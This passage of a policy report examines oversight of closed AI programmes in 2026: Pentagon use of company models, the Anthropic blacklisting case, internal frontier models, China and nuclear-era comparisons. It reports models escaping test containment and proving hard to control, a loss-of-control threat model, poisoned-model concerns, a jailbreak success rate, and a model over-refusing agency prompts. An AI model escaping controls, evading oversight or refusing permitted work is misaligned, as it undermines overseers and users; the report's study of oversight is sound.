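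GAO also found that the Responsible AI Division, the central office that is supposed to help, had filled only three of its ten posts. The Pentagon had counted 378 projects by February 2026, or 126 for each of those three people. The council where parts of the department discuss responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four of the ten parts GAO reviewed said they had run into problems during the gap that the council could have helped with. The department had still not finished 29 of the 64 lines of work in its 2022 plan by April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

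The division's lack of independence may be a bigger problem than its size. Officials told GAO that the division's task was to speed up the adoption of AI by building trust through testing and monitoring, and to streamline regulatory barriers. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly combined promotion and safety. In August 2025 the department moved the division's parent office, which had reported to the deputy secretary, under the official in charge of research and engineering. The January 2026 AI strategy then redefined responsible AI to include using models free of suppliers' limits on lawful military uses.

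### What ten projects can show

As GAO warned, ten projects cannot show how common a problem is across the Pentagon. Even in a random sample, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 25 to about 245 of the 378 projects. The true uncertainty is larger because GAO instead chose one project from each of ten organisations. A sample this small can also miss a serious fault completely. If 5 percent of projects had no working way to shut the system down, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 60 percent of the time.

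Although the sample is small, it shows that officials on at least three military AI projects do not know whether anyone will watch the outputs. GAO drew its findings on staffing, the council and the unfinished plan from department-wide records and interviews, so they do not depend on the sample.

The survey ran from June to August 2025, so its answers were more than a year old by publication, although GAO updated the project summaries to March 2026. A legislative aide could get broader, more recent information by asking every project who monitors its system and what the system's error rate was last month. The aide should also ask for the full list of projects. Officials told GAO that the true total was probably above 378, and the inventory that GAO examined in 2022 left out classified activities. GAO has also noted that the Pentagon is exempt from the rule requiring other departments to report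 their uses of AI.

GAO cannot make the Pentagon act. The department agreed by email to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing, but its officials had already said they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation. Nothing had changed by 22 October, according to KJZZ. GAO also told the Pentagon in 2023 to work out who belongs to its AI workforce, and GAO's tracking page still lists a recommendation on this as open. GAO has therefore asked Congress to order the department to carry out two earlier recommendations, on the AI workforce and on which offices are responsible for what.

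### Inspectors general and the privacy board

An inspector general has better day-to-day access than GAO because the office is inside the department and has its own cleared investigators and the power to subpoena documents. But it cannot order a commander to stop using a system, and the defence secretary can block an investigation to protect national security, though Congress must be told within 30 days.

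The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) has already examined the department's AI office. Its redacted report on how that office governs and buys AI, *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, lists one recommendation that the office had carried out and another that it had agreed to. President Trump dismissed the inspector general, Robert Storch, and about 16 others on 24 January 2025, before the 13 February deadline for replies.

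The law required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for the dismissals, and he gave neither. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that they were unlawful, but she did not reinstate the eight inspectors who had sued, because the president could have given notice and dismissed them again a month later. Inspectors general now know that a court may not reinstate them if they are dismissed after finding a favoured AI project unsafe. This could considerably affect what the offices choose to investigate, but the effect would be very hard to measure.

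The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board lost most of its members within days of this. It has five seats, and its members have clearances and can examine secret counterterrorism programmes and publish their conclusions. Officials had described the NSA's bulk collection of phone records as vital, but in its best-known work, in 2014, the board reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Overseers of military AI need the same kind of finding about whether a secret system works.

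In January 2025 President Trump removed the three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board whom Democrats had chosen. That left one member, and the board needs three for a quorum. Two of the three sued and won in a district court, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. Even with full membership, the board could examine an AI model that looks for terrorists in phone calls but probably not one that looks for missile launchers, because its mandate covers only efforts against terrorism.

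### Why courts rarely reach the question

Unlike an auditor or inspector general, a judge can order an agency to stop. But a person who sues must first show a concrete injury, a requirement called standing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a surveillance law because they believed the government was intercepting their calls. The Supreme Court dismissed the case five to four because they could not prove it. A family whose house appeared on a model's target list would have the same difficulty, because the list is secret.

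The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment had crashed in Georgia in 1948, killing nine people, and the widows of three civilians on board asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, and the Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. About fifty years later, a daughter of one of the dead found a declassified copy. It contained almost no information about the secret equipment, but it described poor maintenance, including a failure to make modifications that would have reduced the risk of engine fires.

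If a case gets past these barriers, judges still tend to defer to officials' predictions of harm to national security. Suppliers are the most likely to get a hearing, because they know what happened to them and can show their losses. Anthropic has been in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, and in October it asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its case, according to Bot Mutiny. But a supplier sues to protect its business, which may have little to do with whether a model is safe. People can also sue for documents without showing any injury beyond an agency's refusal to release them, as Protect Democracy has done over the government's framework for testing frontier models.

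The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court works in secret and approves certain kinds of surveillance, usually after hearing only from the government. In January 2009 the government told the court that the NSA had for years been comparing incoming phone records with an "alert list" of 17,835 numbers, although only 1,935 of them met the legal standard the court had set. The NSA explained that nobody there had a complete technical understanding of the system. The judge then required the agency to get the court's approval for individual searches. The court had access to secret information and the power to compel the agency, but for almost three years its judges had relied on descriptions from people who did not fully understand the system.

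### Deeks's double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer, names this problem in *The Double Black Box* (2025). National security agencies are already a black box to the public because their work is secret. Many AI systems are a black box even to their users, who can see the inputs and outputs but can't fully explain how one leads to the other. When an agency uses such a system in secret, an overseer with a clearance can see how the agency uses it but still can't fully explain its outputs.

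Deeks's argument matters because democracies accept secrecy partly on the understanding that insiders will check what officials do. Agency lawyers, commanders and inspectors general are supposed to know why an official did something and whether it was lawful. If an analyst marks a building as a command post because a model scored it 0.93, they may all be unable to explain the score. Deeks asks whether officials can then still act lawfully and competently, and give reasons for what they do.

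People are opaque too. An experienced targeting officer often can't explain a hunch, and nobody can run her through the same decision a thousand times with one detail changed, as they could with a model. An overseer with good test cases can therefore measure a model's error rate without understanding how it works. The problem Deeks describes is more serious when somebody has to justify a single decision, for instance to a court or to a commander who has to decide quickly, because a low average error rate doesn't explain why a particular building is on the target list.

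Deeks's main remedy is a law modelled on the one that governs covert action, which requires the president to approve each operation in writing and inform the intelligence committees, or only eight congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances. Congress would define a set of high-risk uses of AI that need similar senior approval and notification. Deeks would also give overseers more technical help and have the United States agree on some limits with its allies.

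Such a law would put somebody's name on each decision, and the GAO survey suggests that name is often missing. But covert actions are few and each has a beginning, whereas an agency may change a model several times a year. The committees also would not learn a model's error rate from a notice that it is choosing targets. The law would work better if it required the latest test results in each notice and a new notice after every retraining.

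In an earlier article, *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020), Deeks argued that technology companies, allied governments and local officials can partly stand in for the public, because they learn secrets by working with the agencies. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is a hard test of that idea, because the company did object to two uses of its models and the government tried to drive it out of defence work.

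### Whistleblowers

An employee who works with a model every day may know about a failure months before anyone else, and cleared staff have legal ways to report one. Under a 1998 law, an intelligence employee or contractor can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. Other laws protect members of the armed forces and the employees of most defence contractors when they report a danger to Congress or an inspector general.

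These protections have gaps. An urgent concern means something like a serious abuse or a breach of the law, and the definition excludes differences of opinion about public policy. If a model gets 4 percent of its summaries seriously wrong when the agency had promised 2 percent, a manager could call a complaint about it a technical disagreement. Agency leaders can also obstruct the process. In 2019 an inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president to be urgent and credible, but the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice.

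The most effective way to retaliate against a whistleblower is to withdraw their security clearance, because they cannot do their job without it. Since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), judges have generally refused to review the merits of such decisions. Intelligence staff can appeal to inspectors general, but not normally to a court. Anyone who gives classified information to a newspaper risks prosecution, and American law has no public-interest defence for leaking it. Employees in ordinary industry can talk to a reporter, which may be one reason misconduct grew more serious where local newspapers closed.

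One complaint in the nuclear weapons complex changed how engineers worked. Walter Tamosaitis was a manager for a subcontractor on the plant meant to turn Hanford's tank waste into glass. He warned in 2010 that the mixing tanks might not keep the waste moving, which could let solids containing plutonium settle at the bottom and explosive hydrogen build up. The project removed him within days after he presented a list of unresolved problems, and he ended up in a basement office with little to do.

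Tamosaitis wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which investigated and concluded in 2011 that the project's managers discouraged technical dissent. In 2012 the Energy Department halted construction of the parts that would handle the most radioactive waste, and it later tested the mixing at full scale. His complaint was not the only cause, since the board's engineers had already doubted the design. The subcontractor dismissed him in 2013 and paid $4.1 million in 2015 to settle his lawsuit. His warning had an effect because he could take it to an outside body whose engineers could judge whether he was right. Someone with a similar warning about a secret AI model could go to an inspector general or a legislative committee, but might find nobody there able to assess it.

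Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect people who work for AI developers if they report security lapses or a failure to respond to a substantial danger to public safety or national security. They could complain to the Labor Department and eventually go to court, and a company could not make them sign those rights away. The bill does not appear to have passed, so like the others it will lapse on 3 January. It would help an engineer at a company that supplies the Pentagon, but a soldier or an NSA analyst who uses the same model would still have only the existing routes for reporting concerns.

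## Judging the closed AI programmes of 2026

Some closed AI programmes are more open to whistleblowers, auditors and judges than others. The main closed programmes in 2026 are the Pentagon's use of company models on classified networks, the AI companies' use of their own unreleased models, and China's state-linked and military AI. An American government project to build a frontier model is still a proposal. None of the three existing programmes has an overseer that can see the facts, judge them freely and force a change. The companies let outsiders see the most. China's internet regulator has the most power, but it uses it mainly to police political content and has no authority over the armed forces.

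### The Pentagon's classified use of company models

On 9 January, Hegseth signed a memo on making the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). He ordered officials to get suppliers' latest models to the troops within 30 days of public release, and to make this a main criterion when buying. The department's AI office ranks projects by speed and impact, and senior officials see the results every month. A new "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute.

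Hegseth also told officials to eliminate "blockers", in a sentence that lists testing, evaluation and certification. He probably meant that testing was one of the blockers, because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", though he may have meant obstacles to testing.

A month is enough time to check a random sample of a model's summaries against the original recordings, but not to find out how officers behave after relying on the model for six months. The ranking also gives project leaders little reason to look for problems. A leader who holds a model back for a second test drops in the ranking, but one who fields it with a 4 percent error rate may not drop unless somebody counts errors under "impact".

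An overseer needs to know whether each safeguard comes from department policy or statute, because on the memo's wording the board could waive department policy, but it cannot waive what Congress has enacted. The tenets of responsible AI and most internal testing rules are department policy, while Congress requires the operational testers' report on a major weapon and the model assessments due by January 2028. A legislative aide who wants a safeguard to last should get it into a statute.

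On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI companies' technology on its classified networks. Breaking Defense listed Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection. Oracle joined a few hours later, so some reports count seven companies and others eight.

Two months later Congress still did not know the terms. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth on 6 July that the department had disclosed little except that the agreements covered all "lawful operational use". She asked for the full contracts, the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the method for checking targets suggested by AI. She also asked why the department had chosen Reflection. The company had not yet released a model, so independent researchers can't have tested one. Warren firmly opposes the administration, and much of her letter is about policy rather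 than contracts, but asking to read a contract is ordinary oversight. From 3 January her party will be able to subpoena the contracts.

The department had announced, as evidence of success, that 1.3 million employees had sent tens of millions of prompts and deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents in five months. Those figures measure how much employees use the tools, but judging whether they should use them would require an error rate.

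The plan to train company models on secret data would widen the gap between what outsiders can test and what the military uses. The Decoder reports that the department intends to try the method first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. That stage would be a good time for independent researchers to measure how much retraining changes a model, because they could publish their results without revealing secrets. Once a model is trained on secret data, only people with clearances can repeat the measurement.

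The Pentagon does moderately well on access, because GAO and the inspector general can examine classified projects, although GAO needed 25 months to review ten of them. It does badly on independence, because its technology chief, Emil Michael, oversees both the AI office and the board that waives rules, and wrote the justification for blacklisting the one supplier that insisted on limits. It does worst on power, because nobody outside the chain of command can hold back a model.

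### Anthropic's usage policy as an outside check

Until this year, the closest thing to an outside limit on the Pentagon's use of language models was a clause in a supplier's contract. The fullest public account of how the clause worked is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security customers, since March 2025. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one and permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

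Anthropic had no way to check whether anyone obeyed its restrictions on use. It cannot see the military's prompts, and it cannot alter a model or shut it down after delivery. A monitor in Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. If a unit had used the model to profile a million Americans, the company would have found out only if somebody told it.

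In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might get the model without limits by using the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply what the country needs. Lin pointed out that the first threat implies Anthropic is a danger to national security, while the second implies it is essential. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump and Hegseth announced the ban.

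The department had serious arguments. Michael said that at a meeting in December Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits, and no commander should have to do that in the middle of a battle. Officials also worried that a model trained to refuse some requests would refuse at the wrong moment. They had an example from 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the public health agency, though the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic fixed the problem. Michael has also admitted that the department made a mistake by depending on a single model.

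Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous use and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He wrote that the company had never objected to a particular military operation. He also offered several times to help the department switch suppliers, which doesn't fit well with the charge that he wanted a veto.

Nobody has settled the disagreement about safety. Testers could measure whether a model is reliable enough to choose targets without a human, but the question before the courts was whether the government had lawfully punished a supplier.

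On 27 August Lin ruled that it had not. She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law about adversaries who sabotage military systems. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the decision. The day after the formal designation, Michael e-mailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

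Hegseth had also blacklisted the company under a second law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that decision by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The two rulings are compatible because the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers manipulation by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority therefore did not require hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the dissenting judge would have required malice under the second law too.

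For now the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but Lin's order still blocks the wider ban. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

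Even a complete victory would not restore the two limits, because Lin accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers. Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had already moved to other companies' models by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that users of Maven, the military's targeting and intelligence system, preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, much faster than either, but he did not say which model made the fewest mistakes.

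The usage policy therefore failed as an outside check. Anthropic could not see what the military was doing, and its only power was to refuse new terms and lose the business. Nine weeks after it refused, the Pentagon had eight other suppliers. Future suppliers will also have noticed that, under the appeals court's reasoning, ordinary training, safety guardrails and contractual limits can count as manipulation. Anthropic claims that the label has cost it billions of dollars, and few companies would risk that over a clause they cannot enforce.

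The lawsuit revealed information that Congress had not obtained. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operations, comparing its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. Government lawyers first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change it during an operation. They dropped that claim, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and argued in the California case that the company might deliver a poisoned new version.

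This argument assumes that the department's own tests could miss a poisoned model. If so, they might also miss an accidental fault in Claude or any other model, since the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Accidental faults are easier to catch than sabotage because nobody is hiding them, but a committee could still reasonably ask the department which kinds of fault its tests can find.

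### Models that companies keep for themselves

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues argue that a model may be most dangerous before anyone outside the company can use it. They warn that a company could use AI systems for its own research, with each generation helping to build the next, and lose control of them before outsiders notice. Or the company could keep control, giving a few executives enormous power that nobody else knew about. They point out that regulation in other industries starts before a product goes on sale. For example, a laboratory that grows dangerous pathogens needs permission even if it sells nothing.

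They wanted companies to extend their safety policies to internal use, decide which staff and which AI systems may use a new model and for what, and have an internal board oversee that use. When they wrote, the case was mostly theoretical. Since then, OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face during a test, months before the public could use them, and an early version of Mythos has got out of its isolated system.

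In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to Axios, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones that have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

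OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Reports of this kind deserve some caution because the public cannot tell how many people "many" refers to, or whether those who talked to reporters are typical. AI companies also benefit when people think their hidden models are extremely powerful. But Anthropic is selling shares to the public and is unlikely to want investors to hear that it struggles to control its products. The escapes earlier in the year also make the staff's account more believable.

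Anthropic's reply is essentially the argument Stix and colleagues made. An internal model may have access to the company's code, its computers and perhaps the training of its successors, which no customer's chatbot has. If 3,000 engineers each run ten agents, and each agent takes 200 actions a day, such as editing code or calling another service, the agents take six million actions a day. If one action in a million does serious harm, that happens six times a day, and there are no customers to complain about it.

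Perversely, a company that judges its model too dangerous to sell has fewer legal obligations to European regulators than one that sells its model.

The companies still do better than the Pentagon on access, because they have let METR read unpublished data and interview staff. Their employees can also talk to journalists, risking their jobs but usually not prison, and these fears became known only because employees spoke out. The companies' record on independence is mixed, because METR takes no payment from them but needs their permission to return. They do badly on power, because California can fine a company for failing to report but cannot order it to stop using a model.

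### China

China oversees AI through two separate systems, and the civilian one is in some ways stricter than anything in the United States. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. More than 300 services had done so by the end of 2024. The regulator can inspect providers, who must then explain where their training data came from, how it was labelled and how their algorithms work. American developers, by contrast, can decline the federal review of their models.

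A 2024 technical standard requires testers to put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse. The standard lists 31 risks, beginning with content that goes against "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights.

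A model could pass all these tests and still be able to help someone attack a power station. The tests are also a poor way to find out whether a model would deceive its developers. A separate governance framework, which Chinese standards officials revised in September 2025, discusses people losing control of AI, but companies do not have to follow it.

China's 2023 rules exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. This leaves the same gap as in Europe for models that stay inside a company.

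China's military AI comes under the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The commission commands the armed forces and also makes the rules for military networks and data. No civilian regulator, court or newspaper is known to examine the results. The American weapons plants of the 1980s also regulated themselves, but Congress could send its own analysts to study them.

Procurement notices are the best outside evidence about what the Chinese military buys. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study for a Georgetown University research centre, examined more than 2,800 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Such a notice can show that a unit bought software for recognising targets, but not whether the software worked, who tested it, or what happened when it failed. Asking in person has become riskier since 2023,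 when the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm, and broadened the law against espionage.

In January 2024 Bloomberg reported American intelligence assessments that corruption had left some Chinese missiles filled with water instead of fuel, and some silo lids unable to work properly. Outsiders cannot confirm this, but if it is true, inspectors inside one of the country's most important forces either missed the faults or kept quiet about them. Xi had replaced the force's commanders in 2023, so the leadership may have discovered some of the problem by itself.

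Outsiders can check much more when Chinese companies publish their models' weights. In September 2025 CAISI, the American government's testing centre, reported that one DeepSeek model had answered 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. CAISI has an interest in the result because it belongs to a rival government, but any well-equipped university could repeat the test. Foreigners can therefore examine some Chinese models more closely than most American ones, though the results stop applying once a military unit has retrained its copy.

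China's civilian system gives its regulator good access and strong powers but little independence, because the party that sets the regulator's priorities also wants China to lead in AI. For military AI, access, power and independence are all unknown. The military may have capable internal inspectors, as Naval Reactors does, but no outside evidence shows that it does.

### A central government project

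If the United States built a frontier model in a single government project, independent scrutiny would be the main difficulty, as it was for the Atomic Energy Commission. The project would hire many of the people able to criticise it, as Britain's Atomic Energy Authority had before the Windscale fire. If the project replaced commercial development, outsiders would have no public version to test.

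Congress might have more control over a single government project than over today's arrangements. It cannot refuse to pay for a model that Google funds itself, but it could decide each year whether to fund a government project. One director is also easier to question than eight suppliers and the heads of several hundred military projects.

Congress had this kind of control over nuclear energy for thirty years. From 1946 its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had a legal right to be kept "fully and currently informed" by the Atomic Energy Commission, and few committees have had as much influence over an agency. Its members saw the secrets, but many of them wanted the same things as the people they oversaw, and the committee became one of the nuclear industry's keenest promoters. Congress abolished it in 1977.

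A rule that Congress made in the same period is worth copying. In 1957 it required the reactor reports of the Atomic Energy Commission's expert safety advisers to be public, and gave the advisers a basis in law. It was responding to a case from 1956, when the advisers wrote that they lacked the evidence to be sure that a new type of reactor would be safe at its planned site near Detroit. The commission approved construction anyway and did not publish the letter. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant in that reactor, Fermi 1, and part of its fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. The advisers had not predicted that fault, but they had been right to doubt that the builders understood the reactor.

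A law creating an AI project could require the expert board to publish one unclassified page before each major training run, saying whether its members think the evidence is sufficient. Without that requirement, the project would have the same arrangement the commission had in 1956.

### Beside the weapons plants and Naval Reactors

The table's judgement of the nuclear weapons plants is based on the outside bodies that tried to oversee them, while its judgement of Naval Reactors is based on the director's office, which oversees the fleet's reactors from within the government.

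| Programme | Access | Independence | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| US weapons plants, 1980s | Weak: the Energy Department kept releases from the public | Failed: the department set its own safety rules | Weak, then growing as courts and states applied environmental law |
| Naval Reactors | Good: representatives at every land site, and some outside checks | Good: an eight-year director whom fleet commanders cannot overrule | Strong: it can stop work |
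| Pentagon's use of company models | Moderate: auditors can enter, but Congress lacked the contract terms | Weak: one official promotes AI and can get rules waived | Weak: nobody outside the chain of command can hold back a model |
| Companies' internal models | Moderate: good for invited evaluators | Mixed: unpaid evaluators, but the company invites them | Weak: duties to report, no power to stop |
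| China's public AI services | Good for the regulator | Weak: the state also promotes the industry | Strong |
| China's military AI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Central US project (proposed) | Depends on the law that creates it | Fails unless Congress separates the safety board | Could be strong, through funding |

The Pentagon's programme most resembles the weapons plants. In both, officials with a production target judge whether the work is safe, and they treat outside rules as obstacles. The legal arguments are similar too. The Energy Department maintained that hazardous waste law did not apply to its weapons plants until a private environmental group sued and a federal judge in Tennessee ruled in 1984 that the law applied to the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge. Suing to test which laws apply to military AI will be harder, because the Tennessee group could point to a polluted creek, while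 a misread phone call in a secret file leaves no visible damage.

The gap in outside scrutiny is smaller than the historical one in one important way. Nobody outside the government could buy a plutonium trigger and look for flaws in it, but millions of people use ChatGPT. If a model tends to invent sources or confuse people with similar names, users of the public version will probably notice within weeks, and the Pentagon can read about it. Public testing is a poorer guide to a model that has been changed for military use, so a test of the commercial Claude's refusals would have been little help to an officer who used Claude Gov.

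Public testing also does not help assess internal models, or models from a supplier such as Reflection that signs a military contract before releasing anything. A sensible rule would bar agencies from using a model for targeting or surveillance until independent researchers have had several months to test a closely related model. Hegseth's 30-day deadline conflicts with such a rule.

The gap may be larger in other respects. A leak at Rocky Flats mostly affected people downwind, whereas a faulty update can reach every unit that uses the model on the same day. Using several suppliers reduces that danger, and the department deserves credit for ending its dependence on one. But the suppliers train their models on much of the same public text, so all the models will share some errors.

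Evidence of an AI system's mistakes may also disappear. Investigators could still measure plutonium in the soil around the American plants forty years after it escaped, but an agency can delete a retired model and its logs in minutes. Nobody can then establish why the model marked a house as a command post. The record-keeping rule in the Senate's draft defence bill would let an inspector reconstruct a mistaken strike years later, if the agency also had to keep its retired models.
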